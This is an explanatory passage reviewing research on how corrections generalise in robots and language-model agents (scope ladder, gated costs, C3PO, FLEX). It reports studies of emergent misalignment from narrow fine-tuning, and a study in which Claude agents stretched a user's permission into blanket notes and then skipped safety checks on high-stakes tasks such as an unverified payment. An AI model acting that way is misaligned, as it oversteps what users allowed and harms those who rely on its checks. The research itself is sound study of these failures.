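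Researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread. Some think it strengthens a general "bad character" that the model can already imitate, others emphasise the intention the data imply, and others look to the training process itself. The title of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests a simpler process, in which fine-tuning wears away the model's earlier safety training. Domingues and colleagues point out that the competing explanations rest on different models and data, so the existing results can't be used to choose between them.

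More than one explanation is hard to reconcile with some of the results. Tan and colleagues produced broad misalignment by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The replies contained nothing harmful, so if the model inferred a malicious character from them, it relied on associations that the data didn't state. Yet the instruction about being malicious and evil reduced the spread of misalignment in that experiment too. If fine-tuning merely wore away earlier safety training, it would be hard to explain why insecure code caused so much less misalignment when the user had asked for it.

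## Whether the fix applies in a new situation

A person stops a robot that is carrying an open cup of coffee over a laptop, and the robot correctly works out that the person was worried about a spill. The next day it has to carry a sealed bottle over the same laptop, and later an open cup over a phone. Knowing why the person stopped it helps, but the robot still has to decide whether the same concern applies in each new situation.

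Let $S$ be the set of situations in which the person would want the correction to apply, and $L$ the set in which the learner applies it. The learner applies the correction too narrowly if some situations are in $S$ but not in $L$, and too broadly if some are in $L$ but not in $S$. A robot that refuses to carry the sealed bottle over the laptop applies the correction too broadly, and if it also carries the open cup over the phone, it applies the correction too narrowly as well.

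A correction can be applied too broadly or too narrowly, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. Suppose a robot forbids any placement that looks enough like one somebody rejected. To use invented numbers, suppose also that 20 of its next 100 placements would be unacceptable for the same reason.

| The robot forbids placements that look | Unacceptable ones it still allows (of 20) | Acceptable ones it forbids (of 80) |
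|---|---|---|
| almost identical | 17 | 0 |
| similar | 8 | 12 |
| vaguely similar | 2 | 45 |

Each step down the table only adds situations to $L$, so the error in the middle column can't rise and the error in the last column can't fall. To reduce both errors, the robot needs a better measure of similarity or more evidence.

The best place to stop depends on the stakes. If an acceptable action is worth $b$, an unacceptable one costs $c$ and doing nothing is worth zero, a robot that gives an action the probability $p$ of being acceptable should go ahead when

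$$p\,b-(1-p)\,c>0,\qquad\text{that is, when } p>\frac{c}{b+c}$$

If $b$ and $c$ are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If a mistake does nine times as much harm as a success does good, the threshold is 0.9. So the same belief about what a correction meant can justify acting in one situation and holding back in another.

### Memory for repeats, rules for everything else

CRAFT, which Zhang and colleagues published in November 2026, uses different kinds of learner for familiar and unfamiliar situations. The robot learns only which actions the household accepts, and its physical skills stay fixed. For each possible action, three predictors estimate the probability that the action is acceptable.

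The first is a memory that finds the three past scenes most similar to the current one in which the robot has a verdict on the same action. It combines the three verdicts in a vote weighted by similarity.

The second predictor considers about 1,800 explicit rules over what the camera detects, such as choosing the nearest object or keeping a certain radius around the target clear. Each rule $h$ has a weight $w_h$, which changes after every verdict:

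$$w_h\leftarrow\frac{w_h\,\ell_h}{\sum_{h'}w_{h'}\,\ell_{h'}}$$

Here $\ell_h$ is 0.95 if the rule predicted the verdict and 0.05 if it didn't, so one verdict favours a rule that was right over a rule that was wrong by a factor of 19. But after a single rejection, all the rules that forbade the action gain equally, so their ranking still depends on their starting weights. Before each job, the robot also moves 0.2% of the total weight back towards those starting weights, so discarded rules can recover.

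The third predictor is a fallback for requirements that no listed rule can express. For each action, it fits a weighted sum of the detected facts and converts the sum into a probability.

The robot then mixes the three estimates according to how well each predictor has done so far. Predictor $c$ gets the weight

$$\omega_c\propto\pi_c\prod_i\tilde p_c(y_i)$$

where $\tilde p_c(y_i)$ is the probability it gave to verdict $y_i$ before learning from it. The starting weights $\pi_c$ are 0.6 for the rules and 0.2 each for the other two. Suppose that over four verdicts the rules gave the right answer a probability of 0.8 each time, memory gave it 0.5 each time, and the fallback gave it 0.75 three times and 0.25 once. The weights are now about 0.88 for the rules, 0.08 for the fallback and 0.04 for memory.

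If these predictors assign probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 to a new placement, their mixture assigns it 0.35. The robot picks the action with the highest probability, but does nothing if that probability is below 0.5. If it is allowed to ask questions, it asks when the highest probability is between 0.25 and 0.75.

If the robot already has a verdict on the same action in a nearly identical scene, it uses that memory alone instead of the mixture. In the example, the probability would then be 0.9 and the robot would go ahead. Without this exception, rules that had gained weight in new scenes could override a direct memory of the current one, even when the camera had misread a colour. Zhang and colleagues call the whole arrangement the scope ladder.

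CRAFT protects these weights by giving the learner no verdict after a failed movement. If the gripper slipped over a permitted place and the robot recorded a "no", a mechanical fault would reduce the correct rule's weight relative to its rivals by a factor of 19. Separate records also keep the robot from recording a "yes" just because a movement succeeded, since a perfectly executed movement can still put the glass in a forbidden place.

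### Results at 150 simulated sites

The main study used 150 simulated tabletops, each with its own hidden rule. The robot did 40 jobs at each tabletop. For the first four, it received a verdict on every available action, and after that only on the action it took. Each of the other 36 jobs scored 1 for an acceptable action, −1 for an unacceptable one and 0 for doing nothing. In one version every situation was new, and in the other about 62% of jobs repeated an earlier situation. The researchers set their success criteria in advance, and the ladder met all of them.

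| Learner, without questions | Average score, new / repeats | Wrong actions per 100 jobs, new / repeats | Jobs held off out of 36, new / repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant memory | 0.408 / 0.474 | 6.2 / 3.2 | 16.9 / 16.7 |
| Standard memory | 0.490 / 0.597 | 15.1 / 9.4 | 7.5 / 7.8 |
| Scope ladder | 0.564 / 0.650 | 12.4 / 6.9 | 6.8 / 7.6 |

Of the two memory methods, one made few mistakes but did nothing on nearly half its jobs, while the other acted more often and made more than twice as many mistakes. The ladder took fewer wrong actions than the standard memory and held off on slightly fewer jobs. Its average score was higher by 0.074 in new situations (95% interval 0.042 to 0.108) and by 0.052 with repeats (0.027 to 0.079). When both could ask up to three questions per site, the ladder asked fewer and still scored higher, by 0.051 and 0.031 respectively.

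A separate study on another 150 sites tested which parts of the ladder matter. Rules and the fallback, without memory, scored 0.551 in new situations, compared with 0.492 for the standard memory. With repeats, they scored 0.621, compared with 0.653 for the standard memory. Adding memory to the mixture raised the score with repeats to only 0.656, but letting memory decide alone in near-identical scenes raised it to 0.699. So the rules accounted for most of the gain in new situations, and letting memory decide alone in familiar scenes accounted for the gain with repeats.

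In the main study, a robot that knew the true rule would have scored 0.864 in new situations and 0.853 with repeats, far above the ladder's scores. Part of the gap comes from perception. In the component study, giving the rules and fallback perfect information about the scene raised their score in new situations from 0.551 to 0.682, compared with 0.861 for the true rule. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to the sparse verdicts and to the robot's incomplete list of rules. At each site they had deliberately removed the true rule's whole family from the list, so the ladder could only approximate the true rule. When the true rule took a form that even the full list couldn't express, the ladder's lead over memory shrank to 0.022.

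When the household changed its rule without saying so, the ladder did worse than the standard memory, scoring 0.298 against 0.317 in the test with repeated situations and no questions. It kept applying verdicts from familiar scenes, although some were out of date. Zhang and colleagues tried deleting earlier approvals of an action once somebody rejected it in a scene with the same detected facts. In a further study, this raised the post-change score from 0.351 to 0.378, while the true rule scored 0.883. Any such repair relies on a guess about why the verdicts conflict, because a household that rejects what it used to accept may have changed its rule or may be making an exception.

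A smaller pilot compared the ladder with an agent built on OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol. The agent kept retrieved examples, editable notes about rules and a log of its own actions. Both systems controlled a simulated robot that pushed objects on a table. Each did 120 scored jobs in six series, three of which included a rule change.

| | Scope ladder | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs completed acceptably | 96 | 94 |
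| Wrong actions started | 13 | 9 |
| Optional questions | 6 | 11 |
| Decisions that ran out of time | 0 | 7 |
| Completed acceptably after a rule change (of 30) | 21 | 23 |
| Wrong actions started after a rule change | 9 | 4 |

Six pairs of series are too few to show that either is better overall, and the agent's total also depends on the researchers' limit of 60 seconds per decision. But a second pilot, against an adapted version of a system called CarryOn, showed a similar pattern. When the rule was fixed, the ladder completed 56 of 60 jobs and CarryOn completed 49. After rule changes, the ladder completed 17 of 30 and CarryOn completed 22. This may be because notes that a language model can rewrite are easier to revise than thousands of small adjustments to weights, though the pilots didn't test this explanation. Language models don't always find the right breadth either, and in an earlier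 comparison, a small model that wrote its own rules as code mostly made them too narrow.

All of this evidence comes from simulation. A program gave the feedback, which was always correct, and also generated the hidden rules in the main study. Most of those rules belonged to the same five families as the robot's own list, although the robot never had the right family at any given site. People's requirements may not resemble such a list, and their feedback may be late or inconsistent.

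### Attaching a condition to each fix

The scope ladder infers how far a correction reaches from many verdicts. Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, instead write the reach into the correction itself. Their robot runs on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a typed instruction into movements. When the robot is about to fail, a person takes over, shows a better movement, describes the problem in words and labels the type of correction. The system turns this into a "gated cost", which combines a condition for when the fix applies with a penalty for bad behaviour. With the signs reversed to make it a reward, it is

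$$R^c=G^c\left(R^c_{\text{fix}}+\lambda R^c_{\text{task}}\right)$$

The gate $G^c$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. $R^c_{\text{fix}}$ falls as the robot does more of what the person corrected, $R^c_{\text{task}}$ rewards progress on the task, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of that progress. If the person corrected the robot for tilting a mug while putting it down, the gate might be 1 when the mug is near the plate, and $R^c_{\text{fix}}$ might be minus the angle of tilt. The fix then has no effect while the robot washes the mug, when tilting is fine.

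A vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text, proposes the gate and the two rewards. It receives the task, the person's description and the paths of the relevant objects before and during the takeover. The system then checks the proposal against the recordings in three steps:

1. It sets a threshold from the moments just before the person took over, using the mildest violation that occurred while the gate was open. If the tilt had been 5, 12 and 20 degrees, the fix would start to act at anything above 5.
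2. It checks that the average value of $G^cR^c_{\text{fix}}$ was worse before the takeover than during it, and also worse than after the person handed control back.
3. It checks that the threshold would have triggered the fix at least once before the person stepped in.

If a check fails, the vision-language model revises the gate, the fix or both. When several corrections are of the same type, one explanation has to pass the checks for all of them. If the system reaches the revision limit, it keeps the last version, even if that version failed.

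These checks rule out some bad explanations, but many good ones can still fit a single intervention. Any property that improved during the takeover can pass the second check, so if the person both straightened and lowered the mug, a reward for either change could fit. The third check is easy to pass because the threshold comes from the same recordings. Each further correction of the same type can lower the severity needed to trigger the fix but never raise it. The choice among explanations therefore depends largely on the person's description.

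During later tasks, the system finds the same kinds of object in the new scene. If the threshold is crossed, it samples several movements from the unchanged neural network, predicts where each would take the objects and chooses the one with the highest reward. In tests with a real robot on three tasks, with three to six corrections per task, it completed an average of 61.0% of a task's stages, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. In simulation, with five to eight corrections per task, retraining the network on the same corrections raised success by 40% when the scene was reset to the corrected state. The improvement didn't carry over to moved objects or new scenes, so retraining had produced something close to a local repair.

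The most direct test of a single correction involved a coffee machine with a steam handle. From one episode, the robot learned to avoid hitting the handle. The researchers then steered it towards the handle in ten new scenes, and it avoided the collision every time. This is good evidence that the fix wasn't too narrow, but it provides little evidence about whether the fix was too broad, because there were no trials in which the robot should have ignored the correction.

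Pu, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *COUNTERMEM*, tested what happens when agents apply corrections too broadly by removing the conditions stored with them. Their language-model agents solve problems such as writing database queries. Automatic checkers, rather than people, supply the corrections by testing small edits to a failed action. If an agent searches for people over 18 when the request was for people aged at least 18, the stored record includes the change from ">" to "≥" and the condition that the request must include the boundary value. The same edit would be wrong for a later request for people strictly above 18. On look-alike tasks like this, the agents used their memory harmfully 11.8% of the time with the stored conditions and 34.2% without them.

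A correction can also become more general when a system combines it with others. In *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills*, Christie, Dai and colleagues (2026) collected 224 pieces of spoken-style feedback from 20 people who watched a simulated robot do 20 tasks. Their system, MEMO, groups comments about similar actions and objects. A language model then condenses each group, discarding advice that conflicts with program code that has already worked. Several comments about particular doors can become one reusable procedure for opening doors. On five new simulated tasks, MEMO succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 42% for the next-best method. Pooling helped partly by removing irrelevant advice that the robot would otherwise have retrieved. MEMO also uses the language model to broaden individual comments, turning a complaint about hitting the table into advice to stay a safe height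 above it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* describes a related system that widens the robot's features directly in response to one typed correction.

### Training one sentence into a language model

The experiments on insecure code used thousands of examples, so they couldn't show how far a single correction would spread. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, had already studied a case much closer to that. They trained a language model on one sentence of feedback, such as a request to answer specific Python programming questions with code alone. Their method, C3PO, first has GPT-4, then one of the strongest language models, guess where the sentence applies. It uses three kinds of prompt:

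| Kind of prompt | Example | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| In-scope | how to write a queue in Python | follow the feedback |
| Near-scope | whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing | answer as before |
| Out-of-scope | when the Haitian revolution began | answer as before |

GPT-4 writes the first two kinds, and the third comes from an existing collection. The original model $\pi_0$ answers every prompt. For the in-scope prompts, it also revises its answer to follow the feedback, which gives a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$. Training then changes the model $\pi_\theta$ to maximise

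$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\left[\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]+\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]+\lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{near}}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts of one kind, $x$ is a prompt, and $y$ in the last two terms is the original model's reply. The first term rises as the model becomes more likely to give revised replies and less likely to give the originals. Before training, both fractions are 1 and $\sigma$ gives 0.5. If training doubles the probability of $y^+$ and halves that of $y^-$, $\sigma$ gives 0.8. The other two terms reward the model for keeping its old replies where the feedback shouldn't matter.

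Stephan and colleagues tested the method on Mistral-7B, a small open model, with 100 sentences of feedback, half from the researchers and half from GPT-4. They measured how much better the trained model followed the feedback on prompts where it applied, and how much the model's behaviour changed on other prompts.

| Method | Follows feedback in scope (higher is better) | Changes elsewhere (lower is better) |
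|---|---|---|
| Feedback placed in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| The same, but reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Training on the revised replies | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| The same, plus old replies elsewhere | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| C3PO's first term alone | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

The simpler methods show the trade-off between the two errors. Asking the model to reason first halved the unwanted changes but made it follow the feedback much less. Adding old replies to ordinary training had a similar effect. Compared with putting the feedback in the prompt, C3PO reduced adherence somewhat but lowered the changes elsewhere from 0.503 to 0.150. Stephan and colleagues describe the reduction in overgeneralisation as 30%, which appears to be a rounded difference in points, since the score fell by about 70% in relative terms.

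The strength of the constraint also mattered. The model followed the feedback substantially less often inside the scope when the researchers made it match the original model's full set of word probabilities outside the scope, instead of just keeping the original model's replies likely.

C3PO's main weakness is that it depends on GPT-4's guess about what the person meant. If someone asks for shorter emails to their boss, GPT-4 has to decide whether the request also covers chat messages to the boss or emails to a client. Training then builds that guess into the model. The tests can't expose a wrong guess, because GPT-4 also wrote the in-scope and near-scope test prompts. The results show that C3PO can teach a model a given boundary with much less spillover, but they don't show that the person would have drawn the same boundary.

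More recent experiments support preserving old behaviour. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports training four behaviours in two language models, each behaviour under a fixed instruction. The behaviour spread less to other instructions when training also preserved what the model did by default, and when the training instruction was further from the model's default character. That distance predicts which of two training contexts will confine a behaviour better, but not how far the behaviour will spread.

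### Learning from feedback without a stated scope

Several later methods train written feedback into a model's weights without first listing where it applies. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) arranges such methods by how much of the feedback they keep, from the full text of a critique to a single number. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) keep the full text in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*. Their model learns which replies go with which comments. It then generates replies as if it had received a favourable comment and learns from new feedback on those replies.

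Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the message that a person happens to send next. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gives to the $i$-th word or word fragment of its reply, based on the conversation up to that point. The same model then calculates $q_i$, the probability it would have given to that fragment if it had known the person's next message in advance, and compares the two:

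$$A_i=\log q_i-\log p_i$$

Training makes fragments with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. In one example, a person asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. Suppose the complaint raises the probability of the "yes" from 0.6 to 0.9, which gives an $A_i$ of about 0.41, and lowers that of the unwanted explanation from 0.6 to 0.15, which gives about −1.39. The model then keeps the answer and learns to drop the explanation.

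This method assigns blame within a reply quite precisely, and unrelated follow-up messages hardly change the model. But the formula doesn't determine whether the complaint affects only yes-or-no questions or shortens every later answer, which depends on how the network generalises from the conversation. After training on 14,000 real conversations, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B improved on all five benchmarks. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval, a general test of replies, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on a set of hard mathematics and programming prompts. These averages suggest that the combined feedback did little general damage, but they don't show how far any one complaint spread.

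The form of the feedback affects the spread too. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a model in a similar way on criticisms of its solutions to problems. Criticism that followed the model's own steps changed only the parts where its reasoning had failed. A complete reference solution put pressure on the model to change every part, including correct steps, because another solution inevitably differs in wording and approach. The step-by-step criticism led to a score 5.27 points higher. A replacement solution can therefore teach a language model many incidental differences along with the one that mattered, just as a person's push can teach a robot incidental changes.

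### When an assistant writes its own rule

Assistants built on language models increasingly store corrections as written notes, which leave the weights unchanged and are easier to revise. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that turns a user's correction of a coding agent into a rule with a stated scope, which later feedback can update. The right scope is hard to choose, and current models sometimes make it too narrow and sometimes too broad.

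*Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tested whether language models apply a stated preference to new situations that share its underlying reason. They rarely did so without a reminder. Reminding them to consider the user's preferences helped, and some models then scored higher on the new situations than they had on the original preferences without a reminder.

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite error when assistants learn from permission to proceed. In the experiments, agents did low-stakes programming chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The first time an agent asked for confirmation, the user objected that it didn't need to keep asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. Five Claude models from Anthropic wrote 599 such notes, and 93% were broader than the user's instruction. A typical note was an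 instruction not to ask for confirmation before taking actions, with no mention of the chore.

The researchers then gave the notes to agents facing simulated high-stakes tasks, in which a check would have revealed a reason not to proceed. Without a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the check less than 1% of the time. With a note, Sonnet 4.6 skipped the check in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the kind of task. The notes came only from programming, but they had about as much effect on everyday tasks as on programming tasks. The notes also led agents to skip safety checks they could have run without bothering the user.

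The two findings are compatible. A model has to work out the reason behind a preference to extend it to a new situation, but it can extend a permission too far just by leaving out the circumstances. A note that records neither the reason nor the circumstances can lead a model to miss situations where a preference applies and to apply a permission where it doesn't hold.

Better notes would solve only part of the problem. When Liang and colleagues gave the agents the original conversation instead of a note, the rate of unsafe action was usually lower but still between 10% and 60%. Even when the agents could see the user's exact words and the chore they referred to, they often applied those words too broadly. The researchers designed the tasks to provoke such failures and tested mostly one family of models, so the rates don't predict how often this happens in ordinary use.

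The agents also seem to have given too little weight to the change in stakes. A language model that rated the stakes of the tasks on a ten-point scale gave the original chores a median of 2 and the later tasks a median of 9. An agent that thought there was a 70% chance the user's permission still applied would be right to go ahead if a mistake would do no more harm than a success would do good, but not if it would do nine times as much. A mistake could easily do that much harm in one of the simulated tasks, a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

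## What reasons and questions add

In the earlier example of the glass beside the laptop, "Not there" left the robot with 31 possible criteria. If the person adds, "because it's beside the laptop", only the 16 that mention the laptop remain. The robot narrowed the list to the same 16 when the person accepted the original spot with the laptop gone, but that took another delivery.

If the robot also assumes the reason is complete, only one criterion remains, but people often leave out conditions they take for granted.

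### Naming the difference

Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, worked out how much partial reasons can help a learner that sorts cases into classes. Each round has three steps:

1. The learner receives a new case, such as a seahorse.
2. It predicts a class and names a similar case from earlier: a mammal, like a horse.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the teacher gives the right class and a feature that separates the two cases: a fish, because it lives in water.

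The teacher only needs a feature that separates some group of fish that includes seahorses from some group of mammals that includes horses. Living in water can do this, even though it doesn't separate all fish from all mammals. Dasgupta and colleagues assume that the cases fall into $m$ groups, that each group lies within one class, and that for any two groups from different classes, some single feature separates them. The learner doesn't know the groups.

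Its algorithm keeps a list of rules and a default answer, which it takes from the first case. Suppose the robot's first glass went on a mat and was fine, so the default is "acceptable". The robot then judges a spot beside the laptop acceptable, as the mat was, and the person says no, because it's beside the laptop. No rule caused this mistake, so the robot adds one that makes anything beside the laptop unacceptable. Next it judges a sealed bottle beside the laptop unacceptable, as the glass was, and the person says the bottle is fine because it's sealed. The new rule caused this mistake, so the robot narrows it to unsealed things beside the laptop. The algorithm starts with the broadest rule that the reason allows, and later corrections narrow it. Because the robot announces its judgement of every case, the person can also correct a rule that forbids too much. A robot that silently avoided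 the laptop would never find out that its rule was too broad.

The number of mistakes has a limit. Every mistake adds exactly one feature to the list, either as a new rule or as a further condition on an old one. There are at most $m$ rules, because each rule always covers the whole group it was made for, and that group never needs another. A rule gains at most $m-1$ further conditions, because each condition permanently excludes a whole group. The learner therefore makes at most

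$$m\times m=m^2$$

mistakes. With five groups, that is 25, whether the learner has ten features or a million. In the worst case this algorithm makes at least $(m-1)(m-2)/2$ mistakes, so the bound can't fall much.

In a demonstration with 101 animals, seven classes and 21 yes-or-no features, the learner made 14 mistakes before it classified every animal correctly. A program acted as the teacher and explained each correction with a randomly chosen feature that separated the misclassified animal from the one the learner had compared it to. The sea snake needed two corrections. The learner first called it a fish, like a herring, and the teacher replied that it was a reptile, because it had no fins. The learner used this reason to restrict its fish rule to animals with fins, but the reason didn't supply a new rule, and the learner recorded nothing about reptiles. When the sea snake came up again,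 the learner called it an amphibian.

### Letting a reason direct a preference

Many robots learn from positions or images and have no list of named features for a person to choose from. ReCouPLe, which Hwang and colleagues published in March 2026, lets people explain a preference in ordinary words, such as "because the cube is larger". A fixed language model converts the reason into a vector $\psi$ and the task description into a vector $\theta$. A second network learns to convert each trajectory $\xi$ into a vector $\phi(\xi)$ of the same length, and the reward is $\phi(\xi)\cdot\theta$.

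The method splits $\phi$ into a part that points along the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel}=\frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_{\perp}=\phi-\phi_{\parallel}$$

Let $\Delta_\parallel$ and $\Delta_\perp$ be the amounts by which the preferred trajectory's reward exceeds the rejected one's in each part. In the stricter of two versions, training mainly maximises

$$\sum_{\text{preferences}}\left[\log\sigma(\Delta_\parallel)-\lambda\,\Delta_\perp^2\right]$$

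The first term rises as the reason accounts for more of the preference. The second is highest when the remainder gives both trajectories the same reward.

Suppose $\psi=(1,0)$, $\theta=(0.8,0.6)$, and the preferred trajectory's $\phi$ exceeds the other's by $(0.5,1)$. Then $\Delta_\parallel=0.4$ and $\Delta_\perp=0.6$. An ordinary preference learner would increase both, because its loss depends only on their sum. ReCouPLe increases the first and pushes the second towards zero. A further term limits the share of the reward that can come from the reason, so that the network doesn't shift all of the reward onto it.

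Hwang and colleagues tested this on simulated tasks in which a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in the picking and pulling tasks and always blue in the pushing and placing tasks. They then swapped the colours and measured how often the learned reward still favoured the right trajectory. The results below are for picking.

| Training | Exact object data, two tasks | Images, two tasks | Images, four tasks |
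|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences from picking alone | 54.0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Preferences from all the tasks | 60.0% | 16.7% | 53.3% |
| The same, with the reason as an extra training target | 62.0% | 29.0% | 80.7% |
| ReCouPLe (stricter version) | 82.0% | 70.7% | 96.0% |

With image inputs, a reward learned from picking alone led to the wrong cube being chosen five times out of six. ReCouPLe did much better, but with exact object data from four tasks, it scored 86.0% on pulling, compared with 90.7% for preferences without reasons.

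A reason still doesn't show the network what a larger cube looks like. If every larger cube in the data were red, the network could satisfy the whole objective by placing redness along the "larger" direction. In the main experiments, the same reason came with red cubes in some tasks and blue ones in others, which makes colour a poor stand-in for size. Consistent with this, the table shows that every method that used image tasks became more accurate when the number of those tasks rose from two to four. The reason helped the network use the contrast between tasks, but a person who gives one reason for one preference doesn't provide that contrast.

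Not every preference needs a reason. When only a quarter of the preferences had one, ReCouPLe still scored 78.3% on picking with exact object data. Replacing the single sentence with 16 paraphrases raised the score from 82.0% to 86.7%, even though some of them, such as "red cube is larger", mentioned the distractor. Removing the term that keeps the remainder neutral lowered average accuracy after the colour swap from 87.2% to 72.6%. A program supplied all the reasons, and each task had 1,000 preferences, so these figures measure how well accurate reasons work in large numbers.

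### From "laptop" to "all electronics"

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (October 2026) describes FLEX, a system that uses a person's words to change the robot's list of features. Suppose a robot carrying coffee has a feature for distance from a bowl, and the person says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model, GPT-4o, makes up to three edits:

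1. Add: if no existing feature explains the sentence, it writes code for a new one, here the distance from the laptop.
2. Generalise: it infers the purpose of the sentence and widens any feature that the purpose also covers, so "laptop" becomes "electronics".
3. Mask: it checks each feature in turn and removes those that don't matter, here the bowl.

The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. FLEX uses the sentence only to decide which features matter, so it would ignore the difference between "stay away" and "stay even further away".

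The researchers compared FLEX with three simpler systems in small grid worlds. One could only add features, one started with a long list of features and could only mask them, and one used GPT-4o to generate a whole new list at once. Scores run from 0 for the worst possible behaviour to 1 for the best.

| Edits the situation required | Adding only | Masking only | Whole list at once | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
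| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalise | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and generalise | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Generalise and mask | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

In separate trials of the individual edits, GPT-4o got 8.6% of additions, 5.7% of generalisations and 3.8% of maskings wrong. If these errors were independent, about one in six corrections would contain at least one.

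Twelve people then typed corrections for a simulated robot arm, five in a row with each of three systems. They rated FLEX above the adding-only system for doing the task (p = 0.035), understanding what they wanted (p = 0.006) and leaving other things alone (p = 0.047). They also rated it above the masking-only system for understanding (p = 0.031). Participants did not find it significantly easier to use.

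The person in the coffee example never mentioned electronics. GPT-4o arrives at that property by choosing from a list that the designers wrote for each object. The laptop's list is "laptop", "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic", and the phone's is "phone", "lightweight", "metal" and "electronic". A rule based on either "metal" or "electronic" would therefore protect the phone too. GPT-4o can choose "electronic" over "metal" because it has learned elsewhere that coffee can damage circuits, but the option exists only because a designer put the word on the list.

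This is a sensible guess for most homes. But someone might say the same sentence because the laptop holds unsaved work, and not care about an old phone. Someone else might want coffee kept away from library books as well as electronics. The experiments can't show how often the guess suits the person, because the researchers fixed the right preference in advance. Participants with the coffee task had to teach the robot to avoid electronics, whatever they would have wanted at home. The researchers acknowledge that the language model's common sense fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences.

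Three of the researchers' kitchen scenarios start from the same two features, distance from the goal and distance from the fridge, and use the same correction, "Don't burn yourself on the stove." In two of them, the researchers expect the robot to widen "stove" to "heat source", but in the third they expect it to keep "stove" as it is. The starting features and the correction are identical, so any basis for that difference has to come from the rest of the scene.

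A robot can also appear to understand a general reason when it doesn't. In one planned sequence of corrections, the robot has a laptop feature and a phone lies on top of the laptop, so the robot avoids both and the person is satisfied. Once the laptop is gone, the robot carries coffee over the phone, and the person says, "Don't spill on my phone too." The second correction gives much better grounds for inferring "electronics" than the first, because it names another member of the class.

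### Stated rules and remembered cases

If the person states the general rule, the robot doesn't have to guess it. Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *Learning to Assemble Novel Structures with Unfamiliar Parts under Semantic Constraints*, measured how much this helps in a simulation where a robot builds toy trucks. Some parts fit together physically but break a rule, such as "Coloured parts of a dump truck must not be yellow". If the teacher only swaps a yellow part for a red one, the robot can't tell whether yellow is forbidden or red is required, or whether the rule covers every truck.

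Three versions of the robot learned the names of parts from the teacher. The first stored nothing else. The second also remembered each correction as a specific case, such as not using a blue cabin of one type on a dump truck when a red cabin of another type is available. The third received a sentence stating the rule it had broken and translated it into logic for its planner. Each version worked through 30 series of 40 building tasks.

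The robot with rules made the fewest mistakes over a series. Remembering cases gave no reliable advantage over remembering only the names. The three robots recognised parts about equally well, so the rules helped by changing which parts the robot chose. Cases did so little because it could take many of them to cover what a rule covers in one sentence. To keep just one type of yellow part off dump trucks, the robot could need four cases, one for each other colour of replacement, and the domain has 13 types of coloured part.

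This is a comparison with the narrowest possible memory. Park and colleagues deliberately stored every detail of each case and did not look for what cases had in common. They suggest that as future work. The teacher's rules were also always correct, whereas a household might not be able to state its own rules so exactly.

Putting a correction into words doesn't by itself make it general. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) turn a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds" into a brief adjustment to a robot's movements, which they replay on later attempts at the same task. After they moved a real robot's base, replaying the adjustment raised its success at picking up and placing an object from 10 out of 30 to 30 out of 30 in each of two conditions. But the robot learned nothing it could use in another task. In one simulated task, replaying the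 adjustment on every attempt fixed 5 of 9 failures but made 8 of 41 successful attempts fail.

### Finding out what to ask

People may not realise which reason a robot is missing. Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, the method that Merker and colleagues developed, looks for likely gaps in a set of demonstrations. If people pay attention to a feature, its value should be similar each time, and if they neglect it, the value should vary. The robot measures the variance $s_i^2$ of each feature and compares it with the variances that simulated demonstrators produce when they do or don't attend to that feature. The probability that $H$ is the set of neglected features is then

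$$P(H\mid s^2)\propto P(H)\prod_{i\in H}P(s_i^2\mid\text{neglected})\prod_{i\notin H}P(s_i^2\mid\text{attended})$$

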